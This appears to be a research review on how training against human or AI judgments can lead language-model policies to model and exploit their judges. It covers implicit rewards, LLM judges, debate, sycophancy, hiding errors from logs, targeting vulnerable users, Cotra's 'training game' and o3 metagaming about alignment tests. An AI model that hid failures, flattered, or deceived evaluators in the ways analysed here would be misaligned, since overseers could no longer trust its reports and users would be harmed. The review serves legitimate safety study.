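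A policy can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing them need not make it a poor judge. Razin and colleagues showed this by training policies on a task whose answers are much easier to check than to find: a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward, which measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, yet the same policies never produced a correct route. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its implicit reward is high, but the answer will almost never appear. An auditor who reads only a policy's outputs can therefore miss much of what its implicit reward could predict about verdicts.

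### Getting at an implicit reward

To calculate the implicit reward of an answer, an auditor needs the probabilities that both the policy and the reference model assign to it. When developers have not released the reference model, *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models, sets the reference probability π_ref to 1 for every answer, so the implicit reward depends only on the policy's probabilities.

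This shortcut can reverse the result. Suppose the reference gives the short answer A a probability of one in a thousand and the long answer B one in a million, since any particular long text is improbable. Training halves A's probability and multiplies B's by eight. The ratio of B's probability to A's is then sixteen times what it was under the reference, and with β = 0.5, B's implicit reward is 1.39 higher than A's. Without the reference, A's reward is 2.07 higher than B's, because A is still the more probable text. The auditor would wrongly conclude that training had taught the policy to prefer the short correct answer.

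Even when both the policy and the reference model it started from are available, the implicit reward is a poor measure of the policy's quality. Its average over the policy's own answers is β times a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, and its average over the reference model's answers cannot be positive. The policy's answers therefore always receive at least as high an average reward as the reference model's, whether or not they are better. A separate reward model can give the policy's answers a lower average score, which would show that the policy has become worse by that model's standards.

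DPO's implicit reward is also awkward to correct because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, it exists only after training. A developer who finds that a separate reward model favors long answers can fix it before any policy learns from it. With DPO, the policy has already learned the bias by the time anyone can measure it, so the developer has to change the comparisons or the loss and train again.

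### Judges that follow written instructions

A language model can also judge answers by the principles of constitutional AI or by a rubric. A rubric for the bulb question might give five points for stating 16.7 hours, two for showing the division and one for a clear explanation.

Anyone can read this rubric, and a developer who thinks it rewards explanation too much can change a number. The first item requires almost no knowledge of people, but the last depends on what people find clear, which the rubric does not explain. The judging model learned this from its pretraining and any later human feedback. The same is true of a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer". In both cases, the text indicates which of the model's concepts about people to apply, but the concepts themselves are stored in its weights.

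A rubric contains criteria, not probabilities of choosing, so it is not an explicit choice model. Whether the method has such a model depends on how the developer uses the judge's verdicts. If the judge's comparisons train a reward model or a DPO policy, the loss still includes the Bradley–Terry model, now as an assumption about how a language model chooses. If the developer uses the judge's score directly as the reward, the method has no explicit choice model.

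Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's in 2023, and their results show how much a few words of the prompt can matter, though GPT-4 is now an old model. People preferred DPO's summaries to those from reinforcement learning 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them only 47% of the time when asked which summary was better, but 54% of the time when the prompt also asked which was more concise. The result changed because, without the added phrase, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

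The usual measure of a judge's quality, its rate of agreement with people, would not have revealed this. GPT-4 agreed with individual human verdicts 70% of the time with the first prompt and 67% with the second, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. Both prompts therefore look as good as a human rater, and the first, which picked the wrong winner, looks slightly better. The agreement rate counts all errors equally, but errors that consistently favor one kind of answer add up over many comparisons, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

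Newer models are still sensitive to wording. Zhou and Li asked models to rank four answers, then reworded the prompt being answered without changing what it asked for. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B picked the right answer from a pair 69.8% of the time, almost as often as the best separate reward model (70.0%). But its ranking stayed the same across three wordings in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the reward model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 10%. Part of the reason is that four answers can be ranked in 24 orders, so a small change in one judgment is enough to change the ranking. When the models scored each answer separately, they were more consistent, at 40% and 42%, but less accurate.

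An auditor of such a judge can read and edit the prompt, give the judge any pair of answers and compare its judgments with people's. If the judge is a commercial model, the auditor usually can't access its weights. Correcting the prompt takes minutes, whereas correcting a reward model requires new data and more training. The developer still has to test each edit, because the judge may not apply the new wording as intended.

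### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 for questions on which the judge knows less than the system being trained. Two AI systems argue for different answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticizes it, and a judge picks the winner. In the bulb example, a critic could tell the rater that 1,000 divided by 60 is 16.7. The rater, who had not thought of doing the division, then only has to check it.

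The judge in debate, a person or a stand-in for one, serves as a human model, and training can produce another in the debaters. The debaters are rewarded for winning, so they may learn what persuades that judge, including unsound arguments.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favorable votes. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, who saw the solution and wrote a critique before the judge voted. If the solver's reward was 0.75, the critic's was 0.25.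 The researchers had the correct answers and could use them to check the judge, but did not use them in training.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less accurate, because the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7% and held up through many more training steps. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the decline is more important than the small two-point gain, because developers without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

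These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every prompt, because the judge was biased toward long text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, which also prevent the critic from making some useful points at length. They think debate training probably produces a policy that exploits its judge by default. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

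Growing critiques show that the policy learned to exploit a weakness in the judge, but this could be a simple habit, like writing polished paragraphs for the bulb rater. The same weights produce the arguments for both sides, so whatever the policy learned about persuading the judge could help it defend a wrong solution as well as expose one.

Training a model to persuade seems to teach it something different when it has an opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that language-model judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. It found no such improvement with "consultants", models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent.

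Both experiments used language models as judges, and a model may be a poor substitute for a human judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to both people and models. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the risks of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate.

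Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their accuracy did not improve with a single consultant, who might be arguing for either statement. When several people's votes were combined, with some weighted more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among models, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In most settings, debate did not improve models' accuracy by an amount comparable to people's.

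The contrast is less clean than the title suggests, because the researchers arranged for about half the human judges to begin with a false belief about the topic, whereas these two models began with the right answer 85% of the time and had less room to improve. The 507 human judgments were also spread over five experiments. Still, the same kind of debate moved people toward the truth and at least one model away from it. A developer who trains debaters against a model judge cannot assume that the debaters have learned what would persuade a person, or that the judge's accuracy predicts a person's.

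Debate has one advantage over DPO for an auditor because the judge remains a separate object. The judge can be a fixed model that the auditor tests whenever the debaters change. These tests need fresh arguments, because in Kenton and colleagues' baseline the judge's verdicts became less accurate as the policy's answers changed, even though the judge's weights stayed the same. What the debaters have learned about the judge, however, is not stored separately.

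### Roles and objects

| Method | Choice formula | What predicts or delivers verdicts | What an auditor can examine apart from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | Bradley–Terry, in the reward model's loss | The reward model | The comparisons and the reward model |
| DPO | Bradley–Terry, in the policy's loss | The policy, measured against the reference | The comparisons and the reference |
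| Language-model judge | Bradley–Terry if its comparisons train another model, none if its score is the reward | The judging model, following a prompt | The prompt, the verdicts and, for an open model, the weights |
| Debate | None in Kenton and colleagues' version | A person or a model standing in for one | The judge and the transcripts |

In all four methods, an emergent judge model would be in the policy's weights. The three kinds of human model are roles, and one network can fill several. *From Constitutions to Control*, for example, takes its rankings from the model it is fine-tuning. If a developer trained that model on its own rankings with DPO, the same weights would produce the rankings, predict them and learn from them. The auditor would have only the prompt, the recorded rankings and a copy of the model from before training to examine outside the policy.

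A developer who has merged the roles can still train a separate, ordinary reward model on the same comparisons and inspect it. This is a sensible way to look for problems in the data, such as a preference for polish over correct arithmetic. It is a less reliable way to learn about the policy, because Razin and colleagues' two kinds of model gave different results on reworded answers even though they were trained on identical comparisons.

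## Why optimization against judgments can produce a model of the judge

Reinforcement learning uses only an answer's score, so it reinforces answers that scored well for looking right in the same way as answers that scored well for being right. This matters only when approval and quality disagree, because the model can then use information about the judge to get higher scores with worse answers.

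### What it is worth to tell raters apart

Suppose half the raters who see the light bulb question are careful and half are hurried. Each rater sees one answer and approves or rejects it.

| Answer | Approval from careful raters | Approval from hurried raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Polished but wrong | 10% | 80% | 45% |

A policy that always gives the correct answer gets approval 65% of the time, and one that always gives the polished answer gets it 45% of the time. A policy that gives careful raters the correct answer and hurried raters the polished one gets approval 85% of the time. Telling the raters apart therefore raises approval by 20 points over always answering correctly, but it cuts the share of correct answers from 100% to 50%.

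The policy needs some sign of who is judging, which users' own messages can provide when they rate a chatbot's replies. Suppose hurried users type in fragments, careful users write full sentences, and the policy starts out giving a polished answer half the time and a correct one the other half. After a fragment, the polished answer gets 40 points more approval, so training makes it more likely in that context. After a full sentence, the correct answer gets 80 points more, so training makes the correct answer more likely. Training can thus make the choice of answer depend on anything in the network that already responds differently to fragments and full sentences. This doesn't require the policy to have a goal of pleasing people, and the training algorithm doesn't represent raters.

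The sign has to be fairly reliable. If it indicates the right type of rater with probability q, a policy that follows it wins approval with probability 0.25 + 0.6q. This beats the 65% from always being correct only if q is above two-thirds. The raters also have to differ. If 95% of them are hurried, always giving the polished answer wins approval 76.5% of the time, and telling raters apart adds only four percentage points, or nothing if all of them are hurried.

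A reward model would not remove the incentive to model the judge. Its input includes the prompt, though not the rater's identity. If the comparisons show that people who write prompts in fragments prefer polished answers, the reward model will score polished answers higher for such prompts, and the policy can learn the pattern from those scores. One rater's scrutiny can also vary by type of claim. A rater who checks arithmetic but takes historical claims on trust rewards a policy for distinguishing claims that will be checked from those that won't.

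### Habits, cues and beliefs

A policy can benefit from its judge's weaknesses in at least three ways, which require different amounts of knowledge. It can have a fixed habit, such as giving everyone a polished answer. It can respond to a cue, such as giving a polished answer when the prompt is a fragment. Or it can hold a belief about the judge, such as that this person will not check the division, and choose its answer accordingly. It could form such a belief from many kinds of evidence and use it in many tasks.

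All three can produce the same polished paragraph, so one output isn't enough to tell them apart. A better test is to keep the question the same and change the information available about the judge.

| Test | Fixed habit | Response to a cue | Belief about the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the user's fragment as a full sentence | Same answer | Different answer | Different answer, if the wording is the only evidence |
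| Keep the fragment, but state that the judge will use a calculator | Same answer | Same answer, unless training included such statements | Correct answer |
| Ask about currency conversion, which training never covered | Polish again | Polish after fragments, if the cue carries over | Polish whenever the judge seems unlikely to check |
| Find and change the internal estimate of how careful the judge is | No estimate to change | No estimate beyond the cue | Answer changes as if the judge had changed |

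The calculator test is flawed because a policy might treat the statement as evidence that the user wants an exact figure. A better version separates what the user wants from what the judge rewards. The prompt could state that the user needs the right number for a repair and that the grader looks only at formatting. A policy that serves the user should give 16.7 hours with or without the remark about the grader. If the remark changes the number, the policy is using information about the judge against the user's interest.

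The boundaries between the three are not sharp. A policy with thousands of learned responses to cues could pass many tests for a belief, and a belief about judges could be so crude that it covers only arithmetic. A belief that guides action is the clearest case of an emergent judge model, while a fixed habit is not one. A cue response is a borderline case because the policy represents the cue and has learned which answer is rewarded after it, but it may not represent a person who judges.

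### What the policy knows before anyone judges it

A language model's pretraining text contains many examples of people who skim what they read and who misjudge, flatter and grade one another. Having learned that a hurried reader will probably miss a division error helps a model predict that text. A model can learn this and never use it to choose between answers.

A policy that has already learned about people can more easily acquire an emergent model of the judge. Training on verdicts only has to connect what the policy has learned to its choice of answer. This training can also add facts that are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, such as one particular judge's tendency to favor long critiques.

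The starting model may already contain knowledge about raters, so finding that knowledge in a trained policy is poor evidence that training on verdicts produced a judge model. Stronger evidence would be that the knowledge affects the policy's answers only after this training, or much more than it did before. Several researchers predicted such effects on theoretical grounds, and experiments on trained systems later looked for them.

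### Predicting a person instead of answering

Paul Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) describes how training could produce a model of the judge in a way that does not depend on flattery or polish. It considers an AI system trained both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. The training answers cover only questions that people can answer reliably. The hope is that the system learns to report what it knows, which Christiano calls the intended policy. For example, if it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger.

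A system trained to answer questions may learn an "instrumental policy" instead of the intended one. An instrumental policy answers well only because good answers keep the training loss low, and it could do this by predicting what a person would say. The two policies give the same answers on the training questions, but different answers on questions that people could not have answered themselves, where the system's knowledge would be most useful.

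Christiano gives two reasons why training might favor the instrumental policy. First, if 3% of the training answers contain a mistake that people reliably make, an honest policy loses points on those answers, while a policy that predicts people does not. Second, a system whose task already involves predicting people can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, while honest answering may need extra machinery to translate the system's internal representations into ordinary language.

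A companion post, *A problem and three ideas*, describes this as two "heads" attached to one model of the world. Suppose the model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. When a user asks about Alice, the intended head translates this prediction into words. The instrumental head uses the same model of the world to predict what the people who wrote the training answers would say, and it omits the blackmail if they would not have noticed it. Both policies contain the knowledge of the blackmail and differ only in the last step.

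The problem can arise even without human reasoning errors. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes a policy that works out what an ideal reasoner with human concepts would conclude from the available observations. This policy avoids the mistakes that tired or careless people make, but it still leaves out anything the observations do not reveal.

Christiano's Alignment Research Center built its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* around the same contrast, between a "human simulator" and a "direct translator". The center's *ELK prize results* illustrates it with a diamond on a pedestal. In one predicted future the diamond is still there, and in another it is gone, but both look the same to an observer. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both cases, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and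 no in the second. The center discusses rewarding systems whose answers vary more, because the simulator's answers cannot vary when the observations are the same. But a system could also earn that reward with variation unrelated to the diamond.

Better training answers remove only part of the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that if the answers contain no mistakes, telling the truth and saying what the questioner believes score equally well. Training then no longer favors the instrumental policy, but it doesn't penalize it either.

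The argument depends on which policy is easier for training to find, and nobody has derived the answer from measurements. Christiano reports that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expect capable models to generalize in the intended way. Their view has some appeal, since "answer as well as you can" sounds simpler than "predict this particular group of people". The reuse argument also assumes that the system has a good predictor of people and that translating its knowledge is hard. A language model can certainly predict much of what people say, but it has also had a lot of practice at putting facts into words, which may make the translation easier.

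One reader of the companion post objected that the distinction is unclear, because people set up the training and so any "real" answer is ultimately a human one. Christiano replied that he knew of no precise general definition of answering honestly, but that people can plainly be mistaken or manipulated, so imitating them is different from answering honestly. In the bulb example, the right number of hours does not depend on what a hurried rater thinks.

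A reader of the earlier post noted that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that choosing the words a person would use already takes a good understanding of people. Christiano proposes replacing imitation training with training that penalizes an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another. This removes much of the reward for predicting style, but a policy could still gain by predicting which faults its judge will recognize.

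### Judges who see only part of what happened

The two futures with the diamond look the same to an observer, and a judge of an AI agent's work is often in a similar position. A user may rate a chatbot's summary without seeing the web pages it read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does in such cases. They keep the Boltzmann formula but apply it to what the judge believes happened:

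P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])).

Here o and o′ are what the judge observes of two attempts, and E[G | o] is the total reward the judge expects an attempt to have earned, given o. Standard RLHF assumes that the judge sees everything, so it treats this expected reward as the actual reward. Lang and colleagues show that, if comparisons are unlimited and the same events always produce the same observations, RLHF therefore favors the policy whose work looks best to the judge.

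One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the judge reads. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, a failure with a hidden error is worth −4, and not trying is worth 0. If half of all attempts succeed, an attempt is worth 1 on average if the assistant leaves errors visible and 0 if it hides them.

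A judge who finds no message in the log does not know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the judge assigns probability p to a hidden failure, the log appears to be worth −4p. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4p) = 2 − 2p, which is more than 1 whenever p is below one-half, so a judge who is not suspicious enough will train the assistant to hide its failures. In simulations with their own payoffs, Lang and colleagues found that the assistant's behavior switched exactly where their calculation predicted.

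Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better because it makes the judge overestimate its work more than an optimal policy would. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices too much performance to keep the judge from underestimating its work. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the judge would rather not read, because a skeptical judge takes silence as a sign that the assistant did nothing. They prove that a suboptimal policy that looks best to the judge must have at least one of these faults when compared with an optimal policy that does not look best. The same result holds for DPO.

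The proof does not show that the policy has any information about its judge. An assistant that hides every error message is only following a fixed rule. But whether hiding errors increases its reward depends on p, so if some judges are suspicious and others are not, an assistant can get more reward by estimating how suspicious each one is. Partial observation thus creates the same incentive to model the judge as the two types of rater do, even if every judge is careful and reasons well from what they see.

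The incentive disappears if the judge knows exactly how the policy behaves and draws the right conclusions. A judge who knows that the assistant always hides errors sets p to 1, and hiding then looks worth 0, which is its true value. Lang and colleagues also tried building the judge's beliefs into the choice model. In three of four small simulated cases, this produced the optimal policy where standard RLHF did not. A better explicit model of the judge can therefore weaken the pressure for the policy to form its own. But the developer has to know what the judge believes, and even then the comparisons may not determine the reward.

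A policy may hide information for reasons other than gaining approval. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a person makes more errors when given complete information, the best assistant may withhold some of it to make the decision easier, even when the assistant fully shares the person's goals. An auditor who catches a policy hiding a log would still have to find out whether hiding it helped the user.

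### Modeling the training process

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra extends the argument from the person who gives the verdict to everything behind the verdict. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, using human feedback and other measures of success. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and finally to earn reward.

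Cotra expects such a model to understand its own situation well, including how its training works and what its evaluators are like. She compares it to an English major who knows how a professor's political views affect essay grades. Evaluators make systematic errors, so in some situations deceiving them earns more reward than honest work. A model that understands this and plans well can find those situations, and training rewards it for using them. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

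In her account, ordinary safety work does not remove the incentive. When the company catches Alex in a deception, it lowers the reward for that behavior and tests again. This eliminates the deceptions that people can recognize, but Alex still gets more reward from any deception they can't recognize.

Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce models that transform science, and that companies take only basic safety measures. She adopts the first and last assumptions as a starting point for analysis, not because she thinks they are true. They matter mainly for her larger conclusion, that such a model would probably end up taking control from people. Her claim about evaluators requires only that their errors are systematic, that the model knows enough to exploit them, and that training pushes it to do so.

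The last of these is the most doubtful. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a policy sometimes does, so it can't reinforce a deception that the policy never tries. The usual penalty for diverging from the starting model also discourages unusual tactics. And a simple habit may get most of the available reward, as it does when 95% of raters are hurried. But a model that already understands its evaluators can work out new deceptions from what it knows, without having to find each one by chance. Cotra's argument therefore becomes stronger as models get better at planning and their tasks become more varied. It is still a story about a hypothetical model, and Cotra herself calls the story's details unrealistic.

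### Whether the world-model theorems cover judges

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This suggests, but may not establish, that the agent has a model of the judge if the judge is part of that environment.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a policy will show the polished answer to 100 hurried raters and must first commit to getting either at most k approvals or more than k. A competent policy commits to "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at around k = 80, someone who sees only these choices can infer that hurried raters approve the polished answer about 80% of the time.

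In general, if an event has probability P, the estimate P̂ that the agent's choices reveal satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its chance of success can fall below the best possible, as a fraction. For P = 0.8, n = 33 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to just 0.14. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method worked even for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as their average performance was good.

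The theorem assumes a finite, unchanging environment in which the agent can see the full state and every state can be reached from every other. But raters get tired and learn, and a policy cannot see what type of rater it has. The narrow range of goals is a larger problem. A chatbot trained on verdicts about single answers has one goal, approval, and finds out immediately whether it has succeeded. Richens and colleagues prove that for agents with only such immediate goals, no procedure can recover the probabilities from the policy. A policy that gives hurried raters the polished answer shows at most that this answer wins more approval than the correct one, which would be equally true if the approval rates were 2% and 1% instead of 80% and 40%.

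The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often taken to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that does the same thing in every situation. By that standard, a policy of always writing polished paragraphs would count as a model of the judge.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumption that the agent sees everything. The extension works because the goals still refer to the true state of the world, whether or not the agent can see it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Winning approval is such a goal when the policy receives only the verdict and never learns the reason for it.

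*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has stronger results for hidden states and assumes only good average performance. An agent that does well on a set of prediction tasks must have a memory that distinguishes the situations those tasks test, and if its tasks come from a mixture of regimes, it must track which one it is in. But it need not make distinctions that its tasks never test. For example, if every hurried rater hurries through everything, a policy doesn't need to represent whether the cause is fatigue or low pay.

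*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) contains the result closest to the case of the two types of rater. In the paper, an agent reaches the same state in two hidden environments that call for different actions. If it performs nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must differ between them.

In the rater example, a policy that treats all raters alike minimizes its larger shortfall by giving the polished answer a third of the time, which leaves it about 27 points below the best possible approval with each type. Any policy that comes closer with both types must contain some information that distinguishes them. Training on average approval does not guarantee such a policy, because if nothing reveals who is judging, the best available choice is to always give the correct answer, which falls 40 points short with hurried raters.

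None of these theorems shows that the policy has beliefs about its judge. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains information about the environment, but they caution that this does not show what the agent uses that information for. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier theorem, on agents that adapt to changes in their environment, does not show how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. Yamin and colleagues' theorem does concern memory, but a single stored bit recording whether the user typed in fragments would satisfy it.

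## What trained policies have been shown to know and use about their judges

The theorems do not establish what any real policy represents, so researchers have studied how policies behave. Most experiments from 2023 and 2024 compared answers before and after training, or with and without a remark about the user. More recent models write long reasoning before they answer, and some of it is about graders.

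### Agreeing with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, the tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways. The assistants' comments on math solutions, arguments and poems were more positive if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

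In these results, the policy's answer changes with the user's stated opinion even when the poem or question stays the same. A belief about what the user will reward could produce this pattern, but so could a rule of agreeing with whatever opinion appears in the prompt.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to see whether raters encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, although raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six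 percentage points.

Training can turn a small preference like this into a large change in behavior. If agreeing answers win 56% of the time, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24. If RLHF's penalty for straying from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of agreeing rather than disagreeing are about 11 times what they were before training.

Real training gave more mixed results. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes and deferred to their wrong suggestions less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining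 or imitation of written answers probably contributed.

The same reward model did not reliably favor truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model preferred a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose truthful answers less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, although they were not defending opinions they had stated.

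### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes people worse at judging whether a model's answers are correct, which flattery doesn't necessarily do. They trained models with 7 billion weights on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

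For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 people judged reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students judged programs, with ten minutes per program.

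| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

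Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, people made more errors after training than they would have by tossing a coin. They used the full three minutes to read answers both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models to maximize actual correctness, it rose, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed rewards caused the problem.

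A fixed habit can explain these findings. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and they could do so for every reader. A habit of writing programs that handle simple inputs could also explain why incorrect programs often passed tests that the evaluators had just written and the model had never seen, since such programs will pass most simple tests, whoever writes them. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict these tests. Neither training nor testing varied what the model knew about its judge, so the experiment could not detect whether the model had beliefs about the judge.

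Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that their counter-evidence is partial because they did not repeat the whole study, but they consider the bugs serious enough to threaten its conclusions.

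If they are right, the study still shows that some optimized policies can mislead people who are trying to judge carefully, but it does not show that ordinary RLHF produces such policies. The baseline in Kenton and colleagues' math experiment is independent evidence for the general effect, though the judge there was a model.

### Treating users differently

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained policies on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom rewarded manipulative or harmful answers. They report that even when only about 2% of the users did so, the policies learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

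Suppose vulnerable users approve of a harmful answer 90% of the time and a good one 50% of the time, while other users approve of the harmful answer 10% of the time and the good one 70%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, always giving good answers earns approval 69.6% of the time. Giving the harmful answer only to vulnerable users raises this to 70.4%. A developer watching average approval would hardly notice the difference, but when a conversation reveals that the user is vulnerable, the harmful answer raises approval by 40 percentage points, so training reinforces harmful answers in those conversations.

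The policies therefore contained information that distinguished the two kinds of user, rather than just following a fixed habit. Yamin and colleagues' theorem requires this of any policy that does nearly as well as possible with both. The policies may still have been responding to cues, because the cues that identified vulnerable users in training were also available in testing. The users were also simulated, and real people may be harder to tell apart. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using language models to filter out harmful answers during training, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

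On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to the training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

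GPT-4o's sycophancy could have come from a fixed habit of praising everyone, which would earn most of the available reward if most users reward praise. Showing that GPT-4o had a model of its judges would require evidence that it flattered users who rewarded flattery and stopped for those who did not. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

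### Metagaming during o3's training

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can provide evidence missing from its answers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined chains of thought from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at different points in its training. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

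In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt. For example, a model asked to fix some software might speculate about hidden tests that the task does not mention. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model does not decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and even if it is wrong about what the grader rewards.

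The researchers ran the same tests on versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. An automated monitor read the chains of thought, and the main measure was the share of samples in which it found metagaming. For five scenarios they also used narrower measures, such as how often the model considered what the environment rewards.

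Some of the scenarios test alignment, for instance by giving the model a chance to falsify a log. In these tests, the share of samples in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no such scenarios. In tests of difficult engineering work, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that verbalized metagaming also increased during more recent training runs.

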